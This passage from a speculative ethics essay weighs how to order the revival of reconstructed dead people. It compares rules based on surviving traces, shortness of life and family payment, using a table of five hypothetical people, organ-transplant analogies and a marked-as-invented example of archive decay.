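Lead poisoning and malnutrition can harm a child's brain, but nobody has shown that such harm makes a person harder to reconstruct. A faithful reconstruction of a woman with a poor memory would have a poor memory too. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that software might instead score poor people badly because its training data contain too little about people like them. An official who used those scores to decide whom to revive could mistake a fault in the software for evidence that poor people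 are harder to reconstruct.

Their results also don't support the claim about dissenters, since the twins did better for people with moderate views. This doesn't refute the essay, because predicting survey answers is different from recovering a mind.

The essay also claims that one letter from a vanished culture may contain more distinctive information than ten years of social media posts. Revivers might learn a lot about the culture from the letter, but they would also need to know how the writer differed from her neighbours. The essay uses this claim to argue that victims of genocide should be revived early. A better argument is that they suffered a terrible injustice, and that their killers often murdered the relatives who would have spoken for them.

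One proposal is for a public commission to weigh several criteria, including consent and how well a reconstruction predicts facts withheld from the revivers, and to adjust for groups that left few records. Publishing how much each criterion counts would help, but might not be enough to win people's trust. The National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) cites a survey in which two-thirds of respondents thought the American organ system was fair, but about half didn't trust it to give poor people or minority patients an equal chance.

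### Five people and three rules

Suppose revivers are considering five people, all of whom would want to return. The table ranks them under three of the rules.

| Person | Traces | Family's offer | Best traces first | Shortest life first | Family payment first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor, a police chief who had 20,000 people shot; died in 1950 at 66 | Forty years of diaries, speeches and films | $2 million | 1 | 4 | 2 |
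| Lena, a nurse killed in a car crash in 2025 at 30 | Ten years of messages and recordings | $60,000 | 2 | 2 | 3, if the price falls |
| Edward, a mill owner; died in 1890 at 78 | 4,000 letters | $5 million | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Miriam, a schoolgirl shot on Viktor's orders in 1942 at 10 | A notebook, two photographs and a cousin's memories | None | 4 | 1 | Never |
| Agnes, the weaver; died in 1380 at 45 | A court roll and her bones | None | 5 | 3 | Never |

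Reviving the people with the best traces first would put the murderer first and his victim, a girl who left only one notebook, fourth. If revival depended on families paying for it, she would never be revived. Giving priority to those who had the shortest lives would put her first, but the revivers would probably create a different girl because they would have only the notebook to work from.

A person should therefore need enough traces to be revived, but having more than enough shouldn't move them up the order. Viktor's forty years of diaries don't give him a better claim than Lena if ten years of her messages are enough. Miriam and Agnes would have to wait for better methods, which may never come. This is unfair to them, but putting them first wouldn't help them if the person who woke up was somebody else.

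### Where would a mass murderer come?

The ethics committee of the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which manages the American transplant waiting list, holds that being a prisoner shouldn't by itself exclude anyone from consideration for a transplant. UNOS's *Convicted Criminals and Transplant Evaluation* sets out the argument that a court that sentences a criminal to prison doesn't also sentence them to go without medical care. By that reasoning, revivers have no authority to add permanent death to the punishment a murderer received.

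Viktor was never punished, but that doesn't give the revivers the authority to judge him. They also can't be sure that the man they woke would be Viktor. If he were someone new, excluding him would punish nobody, though there would also be little reason to create him.

Revivers could still put Viktor behind other people without treating the delay as a punishment. A prisoner whose kidneys have failed gets sicker while he waits for a transplant, whereas Viktor feels nothing. Waking him would require guards as well as the usual help. It could also distress living survivors and any victims who had already been revived. They should have some say in when he wakes.

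Making him wait until all 20,000 victims had returned would go too far, because many left no usable traces, so he would never be revived. It would be fairer to revive the victims who can return, prepare a secure place for him, and then give him the same chance as anyone else.

Historians might want someone revived sooner if he may know where victims are buried. But the revivers would have filled some gaps in his memory with guesses, so families who relied on his testimony could end up searching the wrong place. Any diaries he left are safer evidence, and historians can read them without reviving him.

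### Does waiting harm the dead?

If the traces are safe, a dead person doesn't experience the wait. That undermines one reason for reviving the earliest dead first. American rules give kidney patients credit for time on dialysis, which is a hard way to live, but Agnes has endured no such hardship in the six centuries since she died.

Delay can still make a second life worse. If Lena returns within five years, her husband and parents will probably be alive, but in eighty years they will probably be dead. Agnes would lose much less by waiting another eighty years, because she has already lost everyone she knew. This is the best argument for reviving the recent dead first. But it applies only to people with close relationships to return to, and only for the first few decades, so it gives Edward no advantage over Agnes.

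When traces decay, the people who left the fewest lose their chance of revival soonest. Suppose an archive loses half of every collection every 200 years, and revivers need at least 30 letters to reconstruct someone. These numbers are invented, and 30 is probably far too few. A man who left 4,000 letters would have enough for about 1,400 years, while a seamstress who left 40 would have enough for only about 83. Reviving the people with the best traces first would therefore favour those who could most easily wait.

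Revivers could copy the seamstress's letters, though, so they needn't hurry to revive her. Turchin recommends that people preserve their own data, as well as data about all of humanity in museums and archives. Digital copies need care too. *The Forgetting Machine* quotes a user who missed the closure of a Microsoft service and lost "almost 3 years of my teenage memories". Volunteers had saved only part of the site.

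Archivists can interview people who knew the dead, though they can't copy memories as they would a letter. If Miriam's last surviving cousin is 92, somebody should ask him about her now, without waiting for a decision on her place in the queue.
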